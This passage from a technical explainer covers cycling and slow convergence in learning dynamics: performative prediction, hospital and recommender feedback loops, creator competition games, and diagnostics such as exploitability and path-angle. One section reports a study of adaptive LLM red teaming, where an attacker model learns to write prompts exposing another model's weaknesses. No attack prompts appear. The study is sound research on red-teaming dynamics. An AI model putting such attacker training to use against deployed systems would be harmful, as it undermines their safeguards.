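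R-Diverse's own run showed little sign of cycling. Li and colleagues tested every solver on 200 questions from each iteration, using GPT-4o to supply the correct answers. The first iteration's solver got 55% of the first set right, and its score fell with each later set, to 41% on the fifth. Later solvers generally did better on the same questions. The solver that each questioner had trained against scored between 47% and 50.5% on that questioner's set, close to the intended 50%.

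The order in these results contrasts with the ups and downs Fan and colleagues found in R-Zero. R-Diverse still lets the questioner react to the solver, so a reactive questioner doesn't inevitably make difficulty swing back and forth. R-Diverse's replayed questions and its penalties on repetition may explain the difference. However, the two teams trained their systems separately and used different models to supply the correct answers, so a fair comparison would have to run both systems under the same conditions.

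## Recommenders and other models retrained on data they have changed

People react to what a recommender shows them, and their clicks become its next training data. This creates a feedback loop even though no opponent is trying to beat the recommender. Other predictions create the same loop. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes congested.

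Perdomo and co-authors named this problem performative prediction in 2020. In their framework, deploying a model θ produces a data distribution D(θ), which can differ from the one the model was trained on. Retraining finds the model with the lowest loss on D(θ). The retraining map is the function from the deployed model to this new one.

A model is performatively stable if the retraining map leaves it unchanged, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data it induces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it induces itself. Suppose loan applicants change their payment patterns to get better scores from a bank's model. A stable model has the lowest loss on applicants as they behave while it is in use, including any gaming. An optimal model might rely on features that are harder to fake, so that applicants game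 it less.

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check stability by retraining once, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would react to every other model. A model that has stopped changing under retraining may therefore still have a higher loss than another model would.

### When retraining is sure to settle

Perdomo and co-authors proved that retraining converges to a stable point if ρ = Lβ/α is below 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, define the three quantities:

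- L is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the distribution can move per unit of change in the model. The distance is the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, or how fast its gradient can change as the model or the data change.
- α is the strong convexity of the loss, or the least curvature it has anywhere. A loss with a high α is shaped like a steep bowl.

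If two models are one unit apart, their data differ by at most L, so their loss gradients differ by at most Lβ. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature of at least α, that difference moves the lowest point by at most Lβ/α. Retraining both models therefore leaves them at most ρ apart. If ρ is below 1, each retraining brings any two models closer and reduces a model's distance to the single stable point to at most ρ times what it was.

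Perdomo and co-authors also simulated credit scoring with applicants who adjust their features in response to the model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly, but not when they reacted strongly. Because ρ is a worst-case bound, retraining may still converge when ρ is above 1, but convergence is no longer guaranteed.

### A hospital that overcorrects

The effect of feedback above the threshold depends on its direction. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two hospital models in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. One predicts which patients will be readmitted, and its predictions are self-negating because a high predicted risk triggers follow-up care that keeps patients out of hospital. The other predicts death. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling.

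Suppose a hospital predicts a readmission rate θ for a group of patients, and the actual rate turns out to be a − bθ. Here a is the rate that would follow a prediction of zero, and b is the strength of the reaction. With squared error, the best prediction is the observed rate, so retraining gives

θ′ = a − bθ.

The stable point is a/(1 + b), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by −b. In this example ρ is simply b.

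Suppose the stable point is 20% and the first prediction is 30%. At b = 0.95, the predictions are 30%, 10.5%, 29.0%, 11.4% and so on. The error halves about every 13.5 retrainings, or more than three years if the hospital retrains every quarter. After the first year the swings would still be 81% of their original size, so slow convergence would look much like a permanent cycle.

At b = 1, the predictions alternate between 30% and 10% forever. At b = 1.1 they run 30%, 9%, 32.1%, 6.7%, and the swings keep growing until the ninth retraining, when the prediction reaches zero. A readmission rate can't be negative, so the growth stops there and the predictions alternate between 0% and 42% from then on.

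The hospital can avoid this by moving only halfway from the old prediction to the retrained one. At b = 1.1, the factor changes from −1.1 to (1 − 1.1)/2 = −0.05, and the successive predictions are 30%, 19.5% and 20.025%. In general, moving a fraction w of the way multiplies the error by 1 − w(1 + b), so a small enough fraction always shrinks the error.

Partial steps don't stabilize retraining when self-fulfilling feedback is strong. If a prediction θ produces the outcome a + bθ, with b positive, each full retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from the stable point by b. When b is above 1, the prediction moves further away in the same direction each time. Moving only a fraction w of the way to the retrained prediction multiplies the distance by 1 + w(b − 1), which is still above 1.

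| Feedback | Full retraining | Moving halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Self-negating, b = 0.95 | alternates, error halves every 13.5 rounds | factor 0.025, settles almost at once |
| Self-negating, b = 1 | alternates forever | reaches the stable point in one step |
| Self-negating, b = 1.1 | alternates with growing swings | factor −0.05, settles almost at once |
| Self-fulfilling, b = 0.95 | approaches from one side, error halves every 13.5 rounds | error halves every 27 rounds |
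| Self-fulfilling, b = 1.1 | runs away, error doubles every 7.3 rounds | runs away, error doubles every 14 rounds |

Under this linear rule, a single prediction can cycle only by alternating between two values, but two predictions that affect each other can go through longer cycles. Suppose a high prediction for video A leads viewers to video B, while a high prediction for B takes viewers away from A. If both effects have strength 1, the errors return to their starting values every four retrainings. Partial steps work here too, except where the combined feedback reinforces some pattern of errors at full strength or more, as in the last row of the table.

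The number of updates between deployments also matters. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that changing a model's parameters does not affect the data until someone deploys the updated model. A later section compares deployment schedules.

### Which signals retraining favours

The condition ρ < 1 requires weak feedback, but recommenders often strongly affect what people click. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies that case by splitting an outcome such as watch time into two parts. One is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as a video's quality. The other is the current prediction multiplied by a feedback strength c, which is positive for self-fulfilling predictions and negative for self-negating ones.

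If clicks depend 10% on quality and 90% on the model's own ranking, the model still ends up predicting quality after repeated retraining. Each retraining shrinks the error by a tenth, so the error halves about every 6.6 retrainings.

When c is 1 or more, plain retraining diverges. Hardt's remedy adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. This divides every retrained prediction by 1 + δ, so the error factor becomes c/(1 + δ), and retraining converges whenever |c| is less than 1 + δ. With c = 1.1, the error doubles every 7.3 rounds without the penalty and halves every 8 rounds with δ = 0.2.

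The penalty also changes where retraining ends up. In this example it converges to ten times the stable signal, so the watch times are wrong but the videos are in order of quality. Without the penalty, the stable point is minus ten times the signal, which ranks the videos in reverse. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Here the point reached with the penalty gives a better ranking, but it is not a stable point of the original problem.

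The ranking is less reliable if some videos respond more strongly to promotion than others. Suppose video A has a quality signal of 1 and feedback of c = 0.5, while video B has a signal of 0.9 and feedback of c = 0.7. Hardt's formula for the end point is the signal divided by 1 + δ − c. Without a penalty (δ = 0), A ends at 2 and B at 3, so the worse video ranks higher. With a penalty of δ = 2, A ends at 0.40 and B at 0.39, which restores the right order.

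Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two retrainings. In the hospital example with b = 1.1, the first three predictions were 30%, 9% and 32.1%, so they changed by −21 and then +23.1 points. The ratio of the second change to the first is −1.1. The predictions alternate because this ratio is negative, and the swings grow because its magnitude is above 1. The stable point is (9 + 1.1 × 30)/(1 + 1.1) = 20%, although retraining never reaches it.

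The calculation assumes that there is enough data to make sampling error negligible and that the signal and feedback stay constant. If either changes between rounds, the ratio reflects that change as well as the feedback. Hardt proves that if both repeat with the seasons and the feedback stays weak enough, retraining settles into a path that also repeats with the seasons. This cycle has an outside cause, like those of the phone-keyboard model.

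When only the ranking matters, a developer can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt proves that the ranking then converges to the stable signal under any amount of self-fulfilling feedback, from every starting point except the exact reverse of the signal. But rescaling can prevent convergence when predictions negate themselves. With a signal of strength 0.4 and feedback of −0.5, plain retraining halves its error every round and so converges. With rescaling, the only possible resting point is the signal itself, but retraining from there gives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 times the signal, which points the opposite way. The rescaled run therefore has no resting point and never settles.

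Language models trained partly on their own output fit the same pattern. Hardt assumes that each new model matches its training data exactly. If those data are 10% real text and 90% output from the latest model, the gap between the model and real text shrinks by a tenth each round. The model doesn't overshoot, because the generated text repeats the previous model's errors instead of reversing them.

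The model converges far more slowly if developers keep all earlier data in a growing pool and real text makes up 10% of each addition. After t rounds the gap is proportional to t<sup>−0.1</sup>, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. With no real text, the model doesn't change, so anyone who checked only for change would think it had converged.

### Stable points that are hard to find

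Partial steps and penalties work in these small examples, but no efficient method is likely to work for every problem. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete when ρ is just above 1. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but a search for one may have to follow an extremely long path. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class and include finding an equilibrium in general games, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

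The threshold depends on the accuracy required. A model is ε-stable if no allowed change in its parameters would reduce its loss on the data it induces by more than ε, judging by the slope of the loss. For ε = 0.001, the problem is already hard with ρ no higher than about 1.07.

The hard cases look simple because they use squared error and the data shift linearly with the model's parameters, as in the hospital example. But they have many parameters, each of which must stay between 0 and 1. A computer could find the stable point by solving a system of linear equations if the parameters had no limits. Because they do, each parameter may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

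Another of their results concerns methods that learn about the environment only by submitting a model and seeing what retraining returns. In the worst case, any such method needs a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a rough approximation. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

Just below the hard region, some methods work better than plain retraining. At ρ = 1, where the hospital's predictions alternated forever, Halpern iteration mixes each retrained model with the starting one and finds an ε-stable point in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that still works when ρ is very slightly above 1.

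These are worst-case results, so a model that keeps changing when retrained may still be easy to stabilise. They also leave the question largely open for credit scoring, because nobody has settled how hard it is to find a stable point in the usual model of applicants who game a classifier. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it may be easier in that model. They proved that the problem is hard when the decision-maker also sets the costs of gaming, for example through audits and penalties.

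### Users who narrow or drift

Recommendations tend to be self-fulfilling, because people are more likely to click on what they see first. The scalar example therefore suggests that loops between recommenders and users narrow or run away more often than they alternate. The main simulations are consistent with this, though they were poorly suited to detecting a cycle.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. They tested each recommender in two ways, training it once after 50 steps or retraining it at every step from the tenth onward on all the data so far. They matched each user with the most similar other user and measured how many of their items overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

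When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated retraining, every recommender except a random one made users more alike than ideal, and this excess similarity kept growing without making them better off. Users who lost the most generally became the most like their nearest match. The conditions differed only in training schedule, so the simulation gives good evidence that repeated feedback caused the lasting effect.

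It gives much weaker evidence about cycles. Users could consume each item only once, and the overlap measure included everything they had consumed so far. If recommendations had alternated between two kinds of item, this cumulative measure would have smoothed out most of the alternation.

Users' tastes can change as well as their behaviour. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in an item as a number that changes each time the item appears. They call the interest weakly degenerate if it strays arbitrarily far from its starting value, even if it sometimes returns, and strongly degenerate if its distance from that value tends to infinity. They prove that interest is strongly degenerate if the size of each change is bounded and interest tends to rise when it is high and fall when it is low.

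Weak degeneracy requires much less and allows returns. A walk that goes up or down by one at random is weakly degenerate, yet it returns to its starting point infinitely often. In the terms used for training runs, a user who follows such a walk is drifting rather than cycling.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated five recommenders that each showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps. All but the random recommender quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The user's interests narrowed fastest under recommenders that predicted them perfectly, and even random recommendations pushed interests slowly towards extremes. The researchers suggest adding new items continually, so that the system can limit how often a user sees any one item.

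Their simulation also includes items for which a click lowers interest, as if the user were getting bored. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but for these items their formula pulls interest back towards indifference on average. Boredom is a self-negating reaction, so a recommender that overreacted to it could in principle alternate between topics. The simulated recommender instead switched to items for which clicks raised interest.

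Field studies have found mixed evidence even for narrowing. According to Jiang and colleagues, Nguyen and co-authors found in 2014 that users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, were shown and chose a narrower range of films over time. Other researchers found echo chambers in political discussion on Twitter, while three studies of online news found evidence against them. On Facebook, people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

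These studies concern diversity, polarisation and exposure to opposing views. To detect a cycle, researchers would need to follow recommendations through many retrainings and test whether the recommendations return to earlier states more often than by chance.

### Creators who chase one another's audiences

Clearer theoretical reasons to expect cycling come from the people who make the content. Creators compete for a limited number of recommendations, so one creator's gain is often another's loss. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) construct a small game in which this competition has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which every creator sticks to a single choice. Two creators each choose one of three topics for three users. With illustrative numbers, the users' satisfaction could be:

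| Topic | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose a recommender shows each of three users the item they like most, and two creators each choose to cover topic A, B or C. Two of the users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever creator has only one user can always gain another by switching topics, which then gives the rival a reason to switch too.

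If both creators choose the same topic, they share the two users who like it, and the third user sees nothing. Each creator then gets 1 user on average, the same as the loser gets when the topics differ. Subtracting 1 from every payoff doesn't change anyone's best response, and it gives Shapley's game. Under fictitious play, even the creators' average choices might therefore never settle. If the third user saw one of the two items at random, each creator would get 1.5 users and the game would be rock-paper-scissors, where the averages converge.

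Softer recommendations don't remove the cycle. If the recommender shows items with probability proportional to satisfaction, A gets 1.6 users on average against B's 1.4, so the creator on B still gains by moving to C. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proved that this problem affects every recommender that always shows something and meets four fairness conditions:

- It never shows users an item that gives them no satisfaction.
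- It shows equally satisfying items equally often.
- What it shows one user doesn't depend on which other users are present.
- It shows a user's favourite item more often than any other.

Under their solution, the recommender sometimes shows the user nothing. It sets each item's probability using the Shapley value, which credits each member of a group with their average contribution to the group's total. When two items compete for a user, the less satisfying one appears with probability equal to half its satisfaction score, and the more satisfying one with probability equal to its own score minus that half.

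In the example, creators on two different topics, such as A and B, now get 1.2 users each on average, while creators who share a topic get only 0.75 each. Once they choose different topics, neither can gain by switching, so the cycle disappears. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proved that, under this rule, creators who keep making improving switches always reach an equilibrium, whatever the users' tastes. The drawback in this example is that the recommender shows nothing a fifth of the time.

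Creators can also compete on quality. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models creators who choose both the style and the quality of their content, with higher quality costing more. In the simplest case, two creators compete for one user. Each gains by slightly outdoing the other, until quality costs almost as much as the user is worth. The loser then does better by giving up, the winner cuts quality to save money, and the competition starts again.

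That sequence follows from the model's payoffs, but Jagadeesan and colleagues studied equilibria, not whether learning reaches them. They proved that an equilibrium always exists in which all creators randomise in the same way. With two users whose tastes have nothing in common, creators may randomise over infinitely many blends of the two styles if costs rise steeply enough with quality. If they drew new choices from this equilibrium each period, content would keep changing without cycling. In a cycle, each creator's choice would be a predictable reply to its rivals' previous choices.

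Other work also focuses on equilibria. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) finds only a handful of studies that follow creators' choices over time. *PPA-Game* (2024) models creators who share the audience for each topic. It finds that a pure equilibrium may not exist and notes that most earlier work did not consider whether creators would reach one.

Creators may not find a pure equilibrium even when one exists. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) assumes that creators make small changes to their existing style, since drastic ones are difficult. In a simple environment with exactly one pure equilibrium, creators following a natural updating rule fail to reach it, which leaves users worse off. This failure doesn't imply cycling, since creators could also stop somewhere else. Like Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's game, this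 is a constructed example, so it shows that competition between creators can have this effect, but not how often it does on working platforms.

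## Telling a cycle from slow convergence inside one run

The damped two-number game is a good test case because simple algebra shows in advance whether a run will converge. The slow spiral uses damping μ = 0.01 and simultaneous steps of size 0.01. It converges, but its distance from equilibrium shrinks by only 5% in the first 1,000 steps, which take it through about one and a half turns. The true cycle is the undamped game with alternating steps of the same size, which never converges.

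Seven tests can help an engineer tell a cycling run from one that is converging slowly. Most need only saved checkpoints, but reducing the step size and freezing one side require new training.

### Exploitability, measured with an imperfect opponent

Exploitability should keep falling if a run is converging slowly, but show no lasting fall if it is cycling. In two-player zero-sum games, GAN researchers call exploitability the duality gap and estimate it using approximate best responses. *A domain agnostic measure for monitoring and evaluating GANs* copies both networks, trains each copy for a fixed number of steps against the frozen original of the other network, and adds up their gains. It uses separate data for training the GAN, training the copies and measuring the result. In a comparison of four GANs on CIFAR-10, this method took 27 seconds, while computing FID took 120 seconds.

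In those experiments, the gap went to zero when a GAN learned every cluster of a toy dataset. It was large and swung widely when the generator kept switching between modes, and it was flat but above zero when a generator settled on a single handwritten digit. An engineer therefore has to look at both the gap's level and its trend.

The estimate is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a copy may fall short of the best response. A high estimate proves that the players are exploitable, but a low one may just mean that the copies were weak. In the slow spiral, exact exploitability is about 50 times the squared distance from equilibrium. The estimate from copies trained for 200 steps at the run's own step size would be only 4% of that.

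The copies find the same share of the available gain everywhere in this game, so the trend would still be right. With neural networks that share can change during training, and if the copies got worse at finding gains, the run would seem to converge. One remedy is to give the copies larger steps. A copy facing a frozen opponent solves an ordinary optimisation problem with no rotation, and with steps of size 1 it would find 90% of the available gain in about 115 steps.

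The copies can also get stuck if training has stopped at a point where both gradients are zero, even if better strategies exist further away. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* shows this with GANs that had collapsed or diverged but still had an estimate close to zero. Adding random noise to the copies' weights before training them raised the estimate for the failed runs and left it near zero for the converged ones. Noise about as large as the standard deviation of the weights worked well, but larger amounts raised the estimate for converged runs too. On the toy data, fewer than 200 training steps per estimate were enough.

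Exploitability can also vary within a lap, so the fair comparison is between whole laps. In the undamped game with x and y each limited to between −1 and 1, exploitability equals |x| + |y|, and its maximum around a circle of constant radius is 41% above its minimum. In the slow spiral, exact exploitability falls by about 6% per lap, a drop that measurement error could easily hide.

Low exploitability also doesn't show that the learners are close to equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved this for optimistic multiplicative weights, the rule that corrects for where payoffs seem to be heading. In two-move zero-sum games with a single equilibrium that uses both moves, the lowest exploitability reached in t steps falls roughly like 1/√t, however difficult the game. Yet for any run length, there are games of this kind in which every strategy in the run stays at least a fixed distance from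 equilibrium. Strategies may therefore still have far to move when exploitability is already low.

### The last iterate against the time average

In a fixed zero-sum game, if the last iterate is exploitable but the time-averaged strategy is nearly unexploitable, that is good evidence of rotation. This check takes little extra work. Averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't average their behaviour, so to play the average strategy, an evaluator can draw a saved checkpoint at random for each game.

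A slow spiral averages out, just as a true cycle does. After 1,000 steps, both time averages are about 0.19 times as far from equilibrium as the starting point. The comparison therefore shows that the learners are rotating, but not whether the rotation is dying away.

The average is more useful for locating the centre. An engineer can average the learners' positions over one full lap, then compare their typical distance from that point in successive laps. This distance stays the same in the true cycle but shrinks by 3.1% per lap in the slow spiral, or 27% after ten laps (about 6,300 steps). For a retrained predictor, the engineer can distinguish a cycle from slow convergence using the ratio of successive changes from the hospital example.

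An average that fails to settle is harder to interpret. In Shapley's game, which isn't zero-sum, the average never settles while play follows the cycle. It can also fail to settle in a zero-sum game whose payoffs change over time. *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2025) studies games whose equilibrium moves back and forth regularly. In one version of matching pennies, the equilibrium moves 2.5 percentage points either way. When the learners circle ten times, 1.5 times or two-thirds as fast as the payoffs change, they trace complicated loops but their time average converges.

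When the payoffs and the learners cycle at the same speed, each change in the payoffs adds to the learners' swing, so neither play nor its average converges. By Fujimoto and colleagues' formula, the swings grow by about 11 percentage points per lap, so learners who start at 50/50 would reach 0% or 100% in under five laps. If the payoff changes also alter how fast the players learn, the average generally fails to converge whenever the learners' average speed is a whole-number multiple of the payoffs' speed. An engineer should therefore check whether the length of a lap matches a day, a week or a training schedule.

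### Looking for returns to earlier behaviour

The most direct test is to compare each checkpoint with earlier ones. Comparing their outputs on a fixed set of inputs is usually better than comparing their weights, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. If the run is cycling, the distance between checkpoints should dip when they are one cycle apart, two cycles apart, and so on. Autocorrelation, which measures how closely a quantity matches its own past values, should peak at the same intervals.

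Some near-returns happen by chance, so the dips should be compared with those of a random walk. In a random walk, the typical distance between two points grows with the square root of the time between them, so points a full lap apart should be about 1.4 times as far apart as points half a lap apart. That ratio is 0 for the true cycle and about 0.016 for the slow spiral. It easily distinguishes both from a random walk but barely distinguishes them from each other.

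To use the baseline on a real run, an engineer can simulate many random walks with steps the same size as the run's and calculate the same ratio for each. If the engineer picks the interval with the deepest dip in the real run, they must do the same in each simulated walk, or chance dips will look like a pattern. Plotting only the two or three directions in which the weights varied most is risky, because random walks in many dimensions produce smooth, wave-like curves in such plots.

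A recurrence plot shows all the comparisons at once. Both axes show training time, and a dot marks each pair of moments when the learner was in nearly the same state. Cycles appear as evenly spaced diagonal stripes. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) sets the threshold for "nearly the same" so that a chosen share of all pairs, such as 8%, get dots. Because that share is fixed, only the arrangement of the dots is informative. For a circle, 8% corresponds to a threshold of about a quarter of the radius. The slow spiral moves inward by only 3% of the radius per lap, so over a few laps its stripes would look the same as the true cycle's.

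Rudd-Jones and colleagues combined these plots with two numerical measures on small games and a navigation task, using eight random seeds for each. The correlation dimension should be near 0 for a fixed point and near 1 for a loop. The Lyapunov exponent measures how fast neighbouring paths separate. In matching pennies, the dimension was 1.15 and the plot had regular stripes, both consistent with a cycle. The exponent was slightly positive, normally a sign of chaos, but the researchers still interpreted the run as cyclical.

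The other results were harder to tell apart. The dimension was 0.44 in both the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the learners settled, and the navigation task. The researchers described the navigation run as a quasi-cycle, meaning that it would settle if noise didn't keep it moving. They based this partly on how widely the parameters varied, which also depends on their scale. They note that such estimates are sensitive to how much of the early run an analyst discards and how they reduce the number of dimensions.

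A quasi-cycle needs a different remedy from a true cycle. Reducing the noise, through larger batches or less random exploration, can show which one is present. In the damped game, halving the noise halves the typical size of the loops, while a cycle that doesn't depend on noise would keep its size. Rudd-Jones and colleagues found that their learners settled when exploration noise was removed by the end of training, but cycled when a small amount remained.

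### Shrinking the step size

Smaller steps should make a run converge if it is circling only because its steps are too large. If the rotation comes from the game itself, the loop should stay the same size and each lap should take proportionally more steps. The table shows how much the distance from equilibrium changes per lap under simultaneous updates.

| Step size | Steps per lap | No damping | Damping μ = 0.01 |
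|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | +37% | +29% |
| 0.01 | 628 | +3.2% | −3.1% |
| 0.001 | 6,283 | +0.3% | −5.8% |
| Limit of tiny steps | | 0% | −6.1% |

At a step size of 0.1, you can't tell from either run that one of the games has an equilibrium that could attract the learners, but at 0.01 the signs differ.

Smaller steps soon take a lot of compute, but two moderate step sizes can be enough. With damping, the distance falls by 3.1% per lap at a step size of 0.01 and by 4.6% at 0.005. This rate is nearly linear in the step size, so extrapolating to a step size of zero gives about 6% per lap, which is the damping's own effect. The same calculation without damping gives zero.

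Runs with different step sizes have to be compared lap by lap, because after the same number of steps, the run with smaller steps has moved less and can look more settled. A schedule that keeps shrinking the steps can also make a run look more settled. Smaller steps also tend to reduce the effect of noise, so a quasi-cycle may shrink as well. Both learners' steps should shrink by the same factor, because changing only one alters their relative speeds and may change the path.

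### A logarithmic time axis

Lengthening cycles are easy to miss on an ordinary plot. In Shapley's game, each stay on one pair of actions makes up 32% of the run so far by the time it ends. A training curve that is flat for its final third is therefore weak evidence of convergence.

On a plot of the same data against the logarithm of time, each lap in Shapley's game fills about one factor of ten on the axis. Laps of constant length crowd together towards the right, and so do the laps of fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, where each stay on an action is only two rounds longer than the last. Engineers should save checkpoints at intervals that grow by a constant factor, so that they have enough data for this test.

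If exploitability is also plotted on a logarithmic scale, slow convergence at a rate that is a power of t appears as a straight downward line. In the 76-move game from the section on fictitious play, exploitability falls by 58% when the run is a thousand times as long, and this decline is easy to tell apart from the level line of Shapley's game.

The main weakness of this test is that it needs very long runs. In Shapley's game, three laps take more than a hundred times as long as the first. A learning-rate schedule whose resets come further and further apart can also produce roughly even spacing, so an engineer should compare the turning points with the schedule before diagnosing a lengthening cycle.

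### Freezing one side

The cleanest way to test whether the environment's reaction causes a cycle is to make several copies of one checkpoint, freeze the opponent or data source in half of them, and continue training them all. Chaney and colleagues made a similar comparison for recommender systems, between training once and retraining at every step.

A learner facing a frozen opponent will still move toward its best response, so movement alone doesn't mean that the opponent's reaction is irrelevant. If y stays at 1 in the slow spiral's game, x moves from 0 to −9.5 in 1,000 steps, far outside the original spiral. But the learner should stop turning back. If it still returns repeatedly to old behaviour, something other than the opponent's reaction is responsible. The test can't distinguish the slow spiral from the true cycle, since both stop turning when one side freezes.

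Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used this control in a study of two language models. One model learned to write prompts that expose weaknesses in the other, which learned to resist them. The question was why the first model's prompts become less varied as it trains. Tava measured how different its prompts for the same task were from one another, relative to the untrained model:

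| Run | Variety kept at iteration 12 | At iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models learn | 89% | 55% |
| Second model frozen | 50% | 52% |
| Both learn, first model at half the learning rate | 99.5% | 71% |

At iteration 12, a learning opponent seemed to preserve most of the variety, but by iteration 24 the difference had almost vanished. The loss of variety therefore didn't depend on the opponent's reaction, although the reaction may have delayed it.

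The estimate of that delay is weak because each condition had only one run. The first two runs already differed by 16 percentage points at iteration 2, before the second model was first updated. In three earlier runs with both models learning, Tava found 70%, 76% and 70% at iteration 12, so the 89% was unusually high. The second model's updates were also small, about 12 optimizer steps each, and stronger ones might have had a different effect.

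The study measured narrowing rather than cycling, but the first model's dominant style alternated between two broad types of prompt even while the second model was frozen. If both models had been learning, an observer might have blamed these changes on the second model.

The third run shows why the results of slowing only one learner are hard to interpret. At iteration 24, its prompts succeeded 53% of the time, close to the 50% in the full-speed run at iteration 12. If the lower learning rate had only slowed the same process, variety should have matched too, but it was 71% instead of 89%. The change in the learners' relative speed could explain this gap, but so could chance differences between single runs.

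### Eigenvalues and the path-angle

Calculating the Jacobian's eigenvalues exactly distinguishes the slow spiral (−0.01 ± i) from the undamped game (±i) without further training. The Jacobian is constant in this game, but in a neural network it changes with the weights, and its eigenvalues indicate stability only near a resting point.

They also take a lot of compute because they require second derivatives. Researchers usually find only the largest ones, which may not include the weakly damped pair that matters most. They must also be computed precisely. The pull in the slow spiral is a hundredth of the rotation, so an error of just over 1% of the rotation's size could reverse the sign of the estimated pull.

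In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) proposed the path-angle, a measure that takes less compute because it needs only gradients. It is measured along a straight line in weight space that runs from an early checkpoint to a little beyond a late one. At each point, it gives the cosine of the angle between the line and the direction in which the gradients would move both networks' weights.

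If the late checkpoint is near an equilibrium that attracts without rotation, the cosine is close to 1 before that checkpoint and flips to −1 beyond it. If there is rotation without attraction, the gradients are nearly perpendicular to the line along most of its length, so the cosine there is near 0. It has a bump near the late checkpoint because the line passes just beside the centre of the rotation, where the circular motion runs parallel to the line. A mixture of attraction and rotation produces both the flip and the bump.

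Berard and colleagues trained GANs with two common losses on a toy dataset, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They found a bump in every case, along with eigenvalues that had large imaginary parts. This was evidence that the rotation in toy models also occurs in GANs trained on real images. At most checkpoints, however, the eigenvalues also indicated attraction, meaning that the networks were near points they would spiral into rather than circle permanently.

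Those checkpoints were the best from each run, and the reported results came from extragradient methods, which resist rotation. So the results don't show how often ordinary GAN training cycles. Standard gradient descent was unstable on the toy dataset.

The generators also ended at saddle points of their own loss, so they could have improved against a fixed discriminator. Their image scores were still good. The true exploitability of such a GAN stays above zero even after its parameters stop changing.

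The path-angle would be misleading on the slow spiral because, away from the bump, its cosine would be 0.01 before the equilibrium and −0.01 beyond it, nearly the same as the 0 for pure rotation. The method also requires a late checkpoint with a small gradient, and the slow spiral's gradient has shrunk by only 5% after 1,000 steps.

### The slow spiral after 1,000 steps

| Test | True cycle | Slow spiral | Can it separate them? |
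|---|---|---|---|
| Exact exploitability | no change from lap to lap | down 6% per lap | only with very precise estimates |
| Time average, as a share of the starting distance | 0.19 | 0.19 | no |
| Distance one lap apart, divided by distance half a lap apart | 0 | 0.016 | only with almost no noise |
| Step size cut to a tenth | 0.16 of a lap | 0.16 of a lap | no, too little of a lap |
| Logarithmic time axis | laps crowd together | laps crowd together | no |
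| One side frozen | stops turning | stops turning | no |
| Path-angle, away from the bump | 0 | ±0.01 | no |
| Eigenvalues | ±i | −0.01 ± i | yes, if accurate |

Most of these failures happen because the run is too short. After 10,000 steps, or 16 laps, the slow spiral's distance from equilibrium has fallen by 39% and its exploitability by 63%, so a simple plot of either would be enough to tell it from a cycle.

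### Runs that stay ambiguous

Sometimes no practical run is long enough to tell a cycle from slow convergence. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024) constructed a family of two-move zero-sum games in which optimistic multiplicative weights converges only after looping for a very long time. At equilibrium, the first player plays one of its moves with only a small probability, about δ.

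Early in the run, the first player comes to favour the main move more strongly than at equilibrium. The second player would now gain by changing its strategy, but by at most δ per round, so its accumulated payoffs take about 1/δ rounds to shift. During those rounds, the main move keeps doing well for the first player and builds up a lead that takes roughly another 1/δ rounds to undo. While that lead shrinks, the second player overshoots the equilibrium. Exploitability is then still above a level that doesn't depend on δ, and the players start another, slightly smaller loop.

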